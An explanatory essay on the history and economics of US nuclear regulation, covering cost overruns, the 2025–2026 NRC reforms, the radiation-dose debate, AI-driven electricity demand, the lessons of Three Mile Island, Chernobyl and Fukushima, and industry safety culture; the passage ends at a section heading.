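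To find out where the money went, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, studied 107 American plants. They used overnight costs, meaning the cost without interest, as if a company had built the plant in one night. They then fitted a learning curve:

cost = constant × (total capacity built so far)^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

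The learning rate is the percentage by which costs fall each time total capacity doubles. Forecasters usually assume a rate between 1 and 10% for nuclear plants. Eash-Gates and colleagues found a rate of −115%, meaning costs rose by 115% with each doubling. They also checked the four most common reactor designs separately, in case a changing mix of designs had hidden some learning. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

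They then broke down the cost of one standard Westinghouse design into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase in cost came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, on-site supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. The reactor model stayed the same, so most of the increase had little to do with its hardware.

But the accounts cannot show why companies needed so many more engineers and supervisors. The government database behind the figures lists many new safety rules, designers' reactions to them, repeated redesign, work that crews had to redo, rigid quality checks and low morale as causes. These causes made one another worse. If a new rule forces a redesign and the builder manages it badly, both the regulator and the builder have raised the cost. Eash-Gates and colleagues had drawings of old and new containment buildings, so they could examine that part of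 the plant in more detail. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, "due only in part to safety regulations". Workers at recent plants were also far less productive than the industry had expected, in the worst case by a factor of thirteen.

Some of the expense came from environmental concerns unrelated to reactor accidents. In the 1960s environmentalists objected that plants were heating rivers and lakes, and many utilities added cooling towers or ponds. In 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC had neglected its duties under a new environmental law, which led to longer reviews and further delays. A study that counts all regulation together would include these costs in the cost of nuclear safety.

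Another approach is to divide overruns among the companies involved. Idaho National Laboratory's *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* describes a model that estimates how much of an overrun each of four groups causes and how much each receives as payment. The groups are equipment suppliers, subcontractors, designers and managers, and creditors. The model is useful for writing contracts, but it shows little about regulation. The regulator is not one of the four groups, so an overrun that started with a new rule would presumably be attributed to one of the companies.

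Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually sceptical of regulation, finds it hard to separate the effects of rules from those of management and design. It thinks the worst cases were those in which changing rules forced crews to rebuild parts of a half-finished plant. It doesn't know whether the rules as a whole were worth their cost, and notes that some, such as those that followed the Browns Ferry fire, responded to real events.

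The evidence that regulation improved safety is also indirect. American precursors suggest a much lower core damage frequency after 1979, when the NRC was requiring new equipment and procedures. But the industry was also reforming itself, and owners had just seen an accident destroy a billion-dollar plant. No comparable fleet went without the new rules, so nobody can say how much of the decline the rules caused.

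Whether the spending was worthwhile depends mostly on how much an accident would cost. Suppose regulation caused the whole decline in accidents, about 10 per 10,000 reactor-years excluding Three Mile Island. If each accident cost $10 billion, the benefit would be $10 million a year for each reactor. If each cost $300 billion, roughly the loss from Fukushima, the benefit would be $300 million a year, which over 40 years adds up to more than Seabrook cost to build. Most core-damage accidents would cost much less than Fukushima, so the benefit is probably well below $300 million a year.

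Safety and cost did not always conflict. The NRC estimated in 1985 that poor maintenance had caused more than 35% of the serious events it had reported to Congress over ten years. It adopted a maintenance rule in 1991, although the industry called it unnecessary. Utilities later found that the rule saved them money, because better-maintained plants broke down less.

Regulation therefore probably did both. The strongest complaint about cost is that rules changed during construction, which made builders pay twice for the same work. The NRC later created a one-step licence, under which it reviews an essentially complete design before construction begins.

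### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

President Trump ordered a much larger change on 23 May 2025, in the executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he argues that the NRC has guarded against remote risks and ignored the drawbacks of doing so, since other sources of energy also harm people, for example through air pollution. He objects that the agency charges applicants by the hour and so profits from slow reviews. He wants nuclear capacity to grow from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050, partly to supply artificial intelligence. That would take about 300 large reactors, or twelve a year.

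The order's main statistic is that companies completed 133 of the reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. This is weak evidence against the NRC because, according to Walker and Wellock, the agency received no applications for construction permits for decades after 1978. But in the nine years from August 1980, it gave full-power licences to more than 40 reactors that were already under construction. Utilities had stopped ordering because electricity demand was flat, interest rates were high and costs were out of control. Reformers can reply that regulation was one reason for those costs. In a government survey, utility executives named regulation as a factor in 38 of 100 cancelled orders, although they had an interest in blaming someone else.

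The order told the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. Among other things, the new rules were to:

- decide on any application for a new reactor within 18 months
- reconsider the standards for radiation doses
- set strict limits on changes to a design once construction has begun
- speed up approval of designs that the Department of Energy or the Pentagon has tested
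- cut the advisory committee to the minimum that the law allows

The limit on changes during construction has the best support in the research on costs. The 18-month deadline is harder to judge. It is about as long as the AEC's average review in 1970, but it would cover permission to operate as well as to build. The order also told the NRC to cut staff, though teams that license new reactors might grow.

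The order also gives the NRC part of the AEC's old duty to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. The NRC's mission now includes "facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", which builds on a 2024 law against limiting nuclear energy unnecessarily. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) describes this as balancing safety with economic and security benefits, which is similar to Libby's argument. The NRC still does not build or sell reactors, so its conflict of interest is smaller than the AEC's was.

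The NRC published many of the new rules in 2026. In July it proposed a 553-page overhaul of licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) calls it possibly the most consequential in a generation. A September proposal covered both licensing and the oversight of existing plants, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

In November the NRC narrowed the work of the advisory committee. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on first-of-a-kind designs, emerging safety issues and other matters where its expertise is most useful. This narrower scope would still have included Fermi 1, but it is less clear that it would have included the larger versions of familiar designs at Dresden and Indian Point, which prompted the committee's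 warning about melted cores in 1966. The change saves time on routine applications, but the committee may miss new problems in designs that seem familiar.

### Test reactors at the Department of Energy

Companies can also test a reactor without an NRC licence if the Department of Energy authorises it. On the same day as the NRC order, President Trump told the department to approve at least three test reactors outside its national laboratories. The department chose ten companies for this programme in August 2025.

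In October 2026, the NRC completed a rule that connects these tests to commercial licensing. Applicants may use data and analyses from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon). Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls the rule the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC completed under the order.

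The rule is more cautious than the order, in which the president told the NRC not to revisit risks that the other departments had already addressed. Applicants must still prove that they meet all NRC requirements. They must also identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the test reactor and the commercial one. The NRC's *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy* presents the data as one more way to show that a design is safe.

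These safeguards matter because the Department of Energy inherited the AEC's task of developing reactors and so has a reason to want the tests to succeed. Tests of a demonstration reactor can show whether power falls when the fuel heats up or whether cooling continues after the pumps stop, but they cannot show that serious accidents are rare. Two years without an accident at one reactor would rule out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above about 1.5 a year.

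### The dispute over radiation doses

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to end a principle that has guided radiation protection for about 50 years. Operators must keep doses to workers and the public below fixed limits, and must also keep trying to reduce them to a level "as low as reasonably achievable". The proposal would drop the second duty, according to *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026). In late August, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) still described it as a plan.

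The duty follows from the linear no-threshold model, the assumption of proportionate risk behind the high estimate of Chernobyl deaths:

extra cancers = number of people × average dose × risk per unit of dose

In 1969 two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, estimated that 17,000 more Americans a year would get cancer if everyone received the permitted average dose of 0.17 rem a year. With about 200 million people, this implies one cancer for every 2,000 rem, added up across the population, which is close to the figure that radiation experts use today. The AEC replied that the whole country could not possibly receive such a dose. Most plants were releasing less than 3% of the radioactivity they were allowed to. Even so, in 1971 the AEC proposed design targets that would cut permitted releases by a factor of about 100.

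The present limit for the public is 0.1 rem a year, about a third of what people receive from natural sources. Under the linear model, each year of exposure at that limit adds a cancer risk of about 1 in 20,000. No study can reliably detect an effect this small among cancers from other causes, so the evidence cannot confirm or rule out the model at low doses.

Critics of the model think it greatly exaggerates the harm. In *Trump's NRC Executive Order*, the pro-nuclear writer Jack Devanney calls it "biological nonsense" because cells repair damage to their DNA, and he argues that it overstates the harm from a release many times over. He also finds most of the order too vague to mean anything. Exaggerating the harm could itself be dangerous, because officials might evacuate people who would be safer at home. At Fukushima, the evacuation killed far more people than radiation did.

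That is a good reason to examine evacuation rules, but a weaker one for ending the duty to reduce routine doses. The duty requires only reasonable reductions, and operators can take cost into account. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) notes that countries around the world have adopted the same principle. Ending the duty could raise doses for workers and people living near plants, but would not in itself make a core more likely to melt.

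### Electricity for AI

The AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the AI industry, objects to the whole effort to speed up nuclear power. In a report for the institute, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that AI companies' demand for electricity has put unprecedented pressure on regulators. The companies hope to obtain between 5 and 50 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop, so Guerra and Khlaaf consider the goal infeasible. They fear that officials will weaken safety rules to try to meet it.

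More specifically, they object that the government is abandoning established dose standards without a tested replacement, and that the NRC is losing independence in the name of an AI arms race. They warn that AI companies' investments in the nuclear suppliers they hope to buy power from could make those suppliers less attentive to safety. They also argue that the public would bear more radiation risk for the sake of data centres that have not been shown to benefit it.

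Guerra and Khlaaf also oppose using language models to write licensing documents. They say that engineers learn how a plant could fail by working out the safety argument themselves, and that a small error could have grave consequences. The first point is persuasive, but they go too far in saying that AI cannot help. Engineers can use a model to search old filings or check a draft and still do the reasoning themselves.

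AI only partly explains the new rules. President Trump names it in the order, but he also cites foreign competition and blackouts in Europe, and the industry complained about excessive regulation long before data centres needed so much power. The objection about timing is stronger. Even if the NRC approved a large reactor in a day, its owner would need years to build it, so faster licensing can do little for a company that wants the electricity by 2028.

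## What changed after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

The American regulator made its largest changes after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The Soviet Union refitted a whole class of reactors after Chernobyl in 1986, and Japan replaced its regulator after Fukushima in 2011. In each case somebody had recognised the danger years earlier, and often had proposed a way to reduce it.

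### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor made by Babcock & Wilcox. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stay liquid. Water was escaping from the reactor, yet the water level in the tank rose, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. After about 20 minutes they closed a second valve behind the first. The fuel survived, partly because the reactor was running at only 9% power.

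The water level in the tank misled the operators because of where the leak was. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed the remaining water up towards the leak, filling the tank while the reactor emptied.

Several engineers understood the danger. In November 1977, Joe Kelly of Babcock & Wilcox suggested that the company tell its customers. According to Devanney, in *A Little Background*, a colleague replied sarcastically that the operators had done the right thing, since everything had turned out well. A senior engineer at the company then warned in a memo that the same mistake at full power would probably have uncovered the core. An official at the NRC and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority raised similar concerns. By then, relief valves had stuck open several times at Babcock & Wilcox plants. The President's Commission on the Accident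 at Three Mile Island (1979) found that no new instructions reached the operators before the accident, although the senior engineer had written his memo 13 months earlier.

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a fault at Three Mile Island 2 made the pressure in the reactor's cooling system rise. A relief valve opened, as it should, but then failed to close. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, because they had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and over a third of the cooling water escaped.

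The control room made the mistake hard to notice. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour and a half behind. Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel. The instruments showed temperature and pressure separately, but none warned that the two readings together meant the water was boiling.

The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the pumps on. But it also blamed their training, their procedures and the control room, and thought an accident like this had been bound to happen eventually. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Derivan draws on his experience as shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977 to defend the crew. The regulators' focus on large pipe breaks had not helped the crew either, because such breaks happen too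 fast for people to respond, while operators' decisions matter most in a slow leak.

In response to Three Mile Island, the NRC required instruments that show the valve's actual position and how close the water is to boiling. Utilities reviewed their control rooms and trained more operators on simulators, where crews could practise accidents they might never see in a real plant. Under new emergency procedures, operators responded to symptoms such as falling pressure and no longer had to work out first which accident was happening, which the crew at Three Mile Island had failed to do. The NRC also opened an office to study faults at operating plants, and the industry founded its own body to share lessons from them.

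The NRC changed emergency planning too. The planning zone around Three Mile Island had extended only 2 miles, but during the accident officials considered evacuating people up to 20 miles away. About 144,000 people left. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004) describes how conflicting statements from officials and exaggerated news reports alarmed them. The NRC then required an evacuation plan for everyone within 10 miles of a plant, which gave state governments a way to obstruct new reactors. New York refused to help plan for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and its owner eventually agreed not to run it. Massachusetts also refused to help plan for the Seabrook plant, just across its border. In 1988 the NRC decided to assume that state officials would help in a real emergency, and it later licensed Seabrook.

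American plants became more reliable after Three Mile Island. According to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, serious events fell from almost 2.5 per plant in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007, and automatic shutdowns fell from over 500 a year to about 50. These figures begin six years after the accident, so they miss the first round of changes. Utilities also had a commercial reason to prevent shutdowns, since an idle plant earns nothing. The steep fall in precursors after 1979 is better evidence that the reforms worked, though it doesn't show how much each one contributed.

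A more specific test came in June 1985, also at Davis-Besse, when the plant lost the normal water supply to its steam generators and the relief valve again failed to close properly. This time an operator quickly closed the valve behind it. But an operator had pressed the wrong two buttons on a confusing panel, which temporarily shut off the reserve water supply. The crew had learned the lesson about the valve, but mistakes were still easy to make in the control room.

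### Chernobyl, 1986

The Chernobyl reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet type in which water boiled in more than 1,600 separate channels through a large block of graphite. Steam in these channels had a positive feedback effect on the chain reaction, which engineers call a positive void coefficient ("voids" are the steam bubbles). The strength of this effect is easiest to judge against β, the share of neutrons that are delayed, because a reactor becomes prompt critical once k exceeds 1 by more than β.

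The designers had calculated that if an RBMK lost its cooling water, k would rise by about 2β and then fall, shutting the reactor down. Later calculations gave a rise of 5β. This change in k, called the void effect, depended heavily on how the plant was run. A fresh core contained more than 200 fixed absorbers, and operators removed most of them as the fuel aged, to get more energy from it. At Leningrad 1, the first large RBMK, the void effect went from −0.2β with 211 absorbers to +5.1β with 32.

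The control rods were also flawed. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water remained in the channel beneath the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so inserting a rod to stop the reaction could at first speed it up in the lower part of the core, and full insertion took 18 seconds.

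Soviet specialists knew of both problems. On 30 November 1975, a fuel channel ruptured at Leningrad 1, releasing radioactivity. The historians Sheretyuk and Karpukhina call it the largest accident of the period before Chernobyl. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect, but a government commission set up afterwards recommended work on a faster shutdown system. Late in 1983, engineers starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania found that inserting the control rods could at first increase the reaction. The same effect was seen that winter at Chernobyl 4, the reactor that later exploded.

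They proposed redesigning the rods and limiting how many the operators could fully withdraw. The chief designer told the other plants that such a limit was coming, but never imposed it. A Soviet commission reported this in 1991. The IAEA published the commission's findings in 1992, together with a reassessment of the accident by its own advisers. The advisers concluded that people had apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

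Secrecy kept the operators at Chernobyl from judging the risk for themselves. IFRF's *Lessons and doubts from the Chernobyl disaster*, which draws on a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, explains that after the Leningrad accident, other plants received instructions about control rods but no account of the accident itself. The staff at Chernobyl therefore thought the matter was minor.

On 25 April 1986, staff at Chernobyl prepared to test whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps after a power cut. They should have completed this safety test before the reactor entered service in December 1983. The grid controller in Kiev asked them to wait, so the reactor ran at about half power for hours longer than planned. Xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core. Soon after midnight, the reactor's power dropped to 30 megawatts of heat, about 1% of full power. The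 operators withdrew more control rods to raise it, but reached only 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700.

In this state the reactor was highly unstable. Hot fuel normally slowed the reaction more than steam sped it up, but below about 20% of full power the steam effect was stronger, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl*. The operators were also supposed to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core, but later calculations indicated that they had only 8. They probably did not know this at the time. The computer needed at least ten minutes to calculate the number, the equipment was 50 metres from the controls, and nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on having enough rods in the core.

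The test began at 1:23:04 a.m. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and three seconds later the instruments registered a rapid surge in power. By 1:23:49 fuel channels had burst. The space around the core could withstand the steam from only two broken channels, but more than two had broken. The pressure lifted the reactor's 2,000-tonne lid, and the rising lid tore the remaining channels apart.

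In 1986, Soviet officials blamed the Chernobyl accident on an extremely unlikely series of violations by the operators, and the IAEA's advisers found this plausible. When the advisers later reassessed the accident, they withdrew several of the charges. For example, no rule had prohibited running the reactor below 700 megawatts. The advisers still faulted the operators for changing the test on the spot after failing to reach the planned power.

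The advisers think that the slowing pumps caused some extra boiling and that the rods then probably made the surge destructive. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test, disputed that the pumps played a part. In a reply published in Nuclear Engineering International, he argued that the automatic controls could handle the small drop in water flow, and that the power did not rise until someone pressed the shutdown button. Dyatlov had gone to prison for the accident, so he had a strong interest in blaming the design. But he and the advisers agreed on the main point, that a safe reactor would not have responded this way to its own shutdown system.

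The repairs began within weeks, which supports the Soviet commission's view that the designers already understood the faults. Engineers put 80 to 90 permanent absorbers in each remaining RBMK and used more highly enriched fuel to compensate. They redesigned the control rods to remove the water below the graphite, and cut the insertion time from 18 seconds to 12. A new system of 24 rods could act within 2.5 seconds. Operators had to keep the equivalent of at least 30 rods in the core, and got a display showing the number.

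Later industry figures put the void effect after these changes at about 0.7β. This is the best evidence that the refit worked, because at that level even a complete loss of water would not by itself make the reactor prompt critical. The operating record is weaker evidence. RBMKs had run for roughly 80 reactor-years before the accident and have run for more than 450 since without another like it, but even if the risk had never changed, there would have been about a 15% chance that the only such accident fell in the first 80 reactor-years. The refit did not give the reactors a full containment, and Russia was still running seven of them in 2025.

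### Fukushima, 2011

In 2002, a Japanese government panel warned that an earthquake capable of causing a large tsunami could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, off the country's north-eastern coast. In 2008, TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, used this assessment in a trial calculation and found that waves at the plant could reach 15.7 metres. The plant's main buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea, and its defences were designed for a wave of about 6 metres. TEPCO's managers doubted the panel's assumption and asked a society of civil engineers to study it further. They gave the regulator the 2008 result on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

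Before the Fukushima accident, a flood at another plant had already shown that water could disable several safety systems at once. In December 1999, a storm pushed water over the defences at Blayais in south-western France and knocked out some of the plant's pumps.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off Fukushima Daiichi's outside power at 2:46 p.m., and about 50 minutes later a 14-metre tsunami flooded the emergency generators. Ayoub, Wainwright and colleagues (2024), in *Resilient design in nuclear energy*, reconstruct what happened next at the three reactors that had been running:

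- **Unit 1** lost its cooling almost at once. The operators had switched off its emergency condenser at 3:03 p.m. because it was cooling the reactor too quickly, and after the flood they could not restart it. Molten fuel had broken through the reactor vessel by the early hours of 12 March.
- **Unit 3** had a pump driven by the reactor's own steam. The operators stopped it early on 13 March because they feared it would fail. They then couldn't lower the pressure enough for fire pumps to push water in, until they opened the relief valves with car batteries. By then the core had begun to melt.
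- **Unit 2** kept its steam-driven cooling until around midday on 14 March, almost three days after the flood. Its containment could not release pressure, because an explosion at Unit 3 had closed the vent valve. It leaked instead, and caused the largest release of the accident.

The overheated fuel cladding also produced hydrogen, which exploded and destroyed the buildings of Units 1, 3 and 4. Unit 4 had no fuel in its reactor, but hydrogen reached it from Unit 3 through shared ventilation pipes.

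Ayoub and colleagues criticise how officials and operators handled the releases. The government did not allow venting at Unit 1 until people nearby had left. The wind blew out to sea all morning, but it had turned inland by the time the operators managed to open the vent that afternoon. Ayoub and colleagues propose using weather forecasts to choose when to vent. This is sensible when staff can choose the timing, but at Fukushima radiation and darkness delayed the operators for hours.

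The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the centre of the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, survived a tsunami of about 13 metres. Its site was 14.8 metres above sea level, largely because Yanosuke Hirai, an engineer at the company that built it, had insisted on high ground. He knew that a great tsunami had struck the region in 869. Fukushima Daini kept one outside power line, and workers there laid about 9 kilometres of heavy cable by hand to get power to the cooling pumps. The staff responded impressively, but their task was easier than at Daiichi because they had electricity and working instruments and faced a lower wave.

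Japan's regulator had been in a poor position to challenge TEPCO. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power, much as the AEC had both regulated and promoted it in the United States. The agency relied on the utilities for expertise, and retired ministry officials took jobs with the companies. Japanese safety guidelines exempted designers from planning for a long power failure, on the assumption that power would soon be restored. In 2012, a Japanese parliamentary commission concluded that the industry had captured its regulator and that the Fukushima disaster was man-made.

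The courts have judged the people involved more leniently. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court held that the state was not liable, partly because the tsunami was so much larger than the one calculated in 2008 that a sea wall based on that calculation would probably not have kept the water out. In 2025 it upheld the acquittal of former TEPCO executives. But TEPCO could also have installed watertight doors or put generators on higher ground, which would have helped against a wave of uncertain size. One air-cooled generator at the plant was above the flood, and it kept running and saved Units 5 and 6.

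Japan set up a more independent regulator in September 2012 and required owners to show that their plants met much stricter rules on earthquakes, tsunamis and power failures before restarting them. In the United States, the NRC ordered every plant to keep portable pumps and generators in protected places. Two depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, hold more equipment that can reach any plant within about a day. Plants with containments like those at Fukushima also had to install stronger vents that staff can open during a severe accident. Japan and several European countries require filters on these vents to trap radioactive particles. The NRC's staff wanted filters too, but the commissioners did not require them.

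Portable equipment works well against common-cause failures, because a flood in the basement cannot damage a pump stored on a hill. The timing at Fukushima suggests that a pump arriving 24 hours after the flood would have been too late for Unit 1, but could have been in place before Unit 3 lost its cooling at 35 hours and Unit 2 at 69 hours.

No plant has faced another accident of this kind, so most of the evidence comes from drills and calculations. The closest real test has been at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, which has repeatedly lost all outside power since 2022 because of the war. Emergency generators kept the fuel cool each time. But its reactors have been shut down since September 2022 and now give off little decay heat, so the staff have far more time to respond than those at Fukushima had.

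### How many people died

Nobody died in the accident at Three Mile Island. The President's Commission cites an estimate of 0.7 eventual cancer deaths among the 2 million people living within 50 miles. With an average of 0.7, the chance of no deaths is about 50% (e^(−0.7)), the chance of one is 35%, and the chance of two is 12%. Some 325,000 of these people would die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect the difference. Walker and Wellock report that careful studies over two decades found no increase in cancer that the accident could explain. The epidemiologist Steve Wing and colleagues disagreed in 1997, arguing that cancer had risen more along the path of the escaping gas and that official dose estimates were too low.

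The explosion at Chernobyl killed two workers, and 28 plant staff and firefighters died of radiation sickness within a few months. Children then drank milk containing radioactive iodine. By 2005, doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people exposed when young, many of them caused by the accident, and 15 of these patients had died.

The later deaths from other cancers are in dispute, because nobody can identify them individually:

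| Estimate for Chernobyl | Population covered | Eventual cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| UN agencies, 2005 | 600,000 most exposed people | up to 4,000 |
| World Health Organization, 2006 | contaminated parts of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia | about 9,000 |
| Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues, 2006 | Europe | about 16,000 |
| OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2010 | widest population, over 70 years | up to 33,000 |
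| Greenpeace, 2006 | worldwide | about 93,000 |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from how many people they cover. The larger ones depend most on the linear no-threshold model, because they multiply a tiny risk by hundreds of millions of people. The UN's scientific committee on radiation has declined to publish any such total because the uncertainty at low doses is too great. The figure for the most exposed people is the most reliable because it depends least on tiny doses, but it leaves out any deaths among people who were less exposed.

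At Fukushima, radiation killed nobody in the short term, although the tsunami drowned two workers at the plant. The UN committee expects no detectable rise in cancer. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson of Stanford University estimated in 2012 that the radiation would eventually cause about 130 cancer deaths, with a range from 15 to 1,100. The evacuation caused about 2,300 deaths, more than twice the top of that range. Many of those who died were elderly or ill, and some would probably have survived if officials had let them shelter in place until proper transport arrived.

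### Old plants and new ones

Three Mile Island 2 had entered commercial operation only in December 1978, three months before its accident, but its operators had scored above the national average in their licensing, according to the news site btw.media. Chernobyl 4 had been running for two years and four months when its accident happened. Fukushima Daiichi 1 was two weeks short of its fortieth anniversary, and the other two reactors that melted were in their mid-thirties.

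These ages rule out any simple claim that new plants are safer than old ones, or the reverse. A plant can also be much newer than its design. Chernobyl 4 was nearly new, but its design dated from the 1960s, and the Soviet commission found that it violated safety rules issued in 1973 and 1974, before the reactor was finished.

In all three cases the main faults were there from the start and became dangerous when something triggered them, so the plant's age at the accident depended partly on how common the trigger was. Pumps and valves fail so often that a plant will probably have such a failure within its first few years. A tsunami that comes once in 1,000 years has only a 0.025% chance of striking in a plant's first three months, but about a 4% chance within 40 years. Common triggers may therefore tend to cause accidents earlier in a plant's life than rare ones do. Three accidents are too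 few to establish this, but it explains the plants' ages better than the idea that reactors wear out. Fukushima's age mattered less because of worn-out equipment than because its owner had kept a low site and old assumptions about tsunamis for four decades while tsunami science advanced.

### Why the warnings failed

Warnings are easy to find after an accident, but nearly all the events that the American precursor programme examined did not lead to one. A critic who points to one ignored memo should therefore also explain how anyone could have picked it out beforehand.

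The warnings before Three Mile Island and Chernobyl pass that test fairly well. The engineers had described the fault precisely, linked it to a serious accident and proposed inexpensive changes. Babcock & Wilcox only had to send its customers a clear instruction, and Soviet officials could have limited the number of withdrawn rods without rebuilding anything. In both cases the information never reached the operators. The President's Commission on Three Mile Island called this a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised and studied safety problems but did not resolve them.

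The tsunami estimate was more open to doubt because it depended on a disputed view of where large earthquakes could occur. It had also reached the people who could act on it. Masao Yoshida headed the TEPCO department that handled the estimate in 2008, and by March 2011 he was the manager of Fukushima Daiichi. Better communication alone would not have been enough. TEPCO also needed a rule for what to do while experts disagreed, or a regulator strong enough to insist on temporary protection until the experts settled the question.

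## Operators, training and safety culture

Most of the American utilities that bought reactors in the 1960s and 1970s had long run coal plants, and they ran the reactors in much the same way. A breakdown at a coal plant costs the owner money but seldom endangers the neighbours, so managers often repaired equipment only after it failed. This habit suited reactors badly, because emergency pumps may stand idle for years and must then start at the first attempt, and the fuel needs cooling even when the plant is shut down. Utilities also trained their operators largely to pass a licensing examination. According to the National Academies' *The NRC's Human Factors Research Program*, the AEC warned as early as 1972 that human factors, meaning how people and equipment work together, were getting too little attention.

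### The naval programme

The US Navy had run reactors differently since January 1955, when the submarine Nautilus first sailed on nuclear power. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme until 1982, controlled the reactors' design and construction and the crews' training. He interviewed officer applicants himself and rejected many. Those he accepted studied reactor physics and engineering for about six months, then operated a reactor on land for about six more before joining a ship.

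Rickover thought nobody was really responsible for a task unless he could name the person who would answer for it. Captains of nuclear ships had to understand their reactors in detail and wrote to him regularly about problems on board. His representatives at shipyards and laboratories reported to him directly, so bad news did not have to pass through the people it embarrassed.

The Navy reports no reactor accident in more than 7,000 reactor-years. American commercial plants have had only one large core melt, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, 7,000 reactor-years would bring 1.4 melts on average, with about a 25% chance of none, so the accident record alone can't show that the Navy was safer. The comparison is also limited because naval reactors are much smaller than commercial ones and the Navy does not have to sell electricity.

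Hiring Navy veterans was not enough to make a utility as careful as the Navy. All four operators on duty when the Three Mile Island accident began had served in the naval nuclear programme, but their training at the plant had not prepared them for the kind of leak that occurred.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The Three Mile Island accident convinced utilities that one badly run plant could ruin them all. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which some people now propose as a model for AI developers. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) traces INPO to a recommendation by the President's Commission on the accident. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the Nautilus.

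In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes poor safety practices before 1979 and credits INPO with much of the improvement that followed. He calls its method "communitarian regulation" because the companies hold one another to shared standards.

The process starts with an inspection. About every two years, a team of around 20 people spends two weeks at a plant. Some work for INPO and others are experienced staff on loan from other utilities. They watch crews at work and compare the work with the industry's best practice, which is usually stricter than the law requires. INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the grades and reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly and companies will let outsiders in.

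The utilities' chief executives meet once a year and learn in private how their plants compare. An executive whose plant has done badly has to face colleagues whose own businesses would suffer if that plant had an accident. The utilities also have a financial incentive, because they insure their plants through a jointly owned company that requires INPO membership and gives discounts for good grades.

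INPO cannot close a plant, but the NRC can. This difference mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where the leadership changed only after the NRC stepped in. INPO had repeatedly criticised the plant in private for years in the 1980s, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner that its senior management had failed, and the company's president and chairman left in 1988.

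INPO's leaders told a presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill that self-regulation had transformed nuclear safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. They were not neutral witnesses, but the commission accepted much of their case. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports the commission's reasons. Every nuclear company depends on government permission to operate and shares the reputation of the worst performer. The industry also has more practical expertise than any agency could match. Only 26 utilities owned the 66 American sites, so their chief executives could know one another personally.

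In *Changing Business as Usual*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that self-regulation by the oil industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective public oversight, and that oversight alone would not be enough either.

Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO's grades predict trouble, or whether INPO gives powerful members gentler reports than they deserve.

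### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

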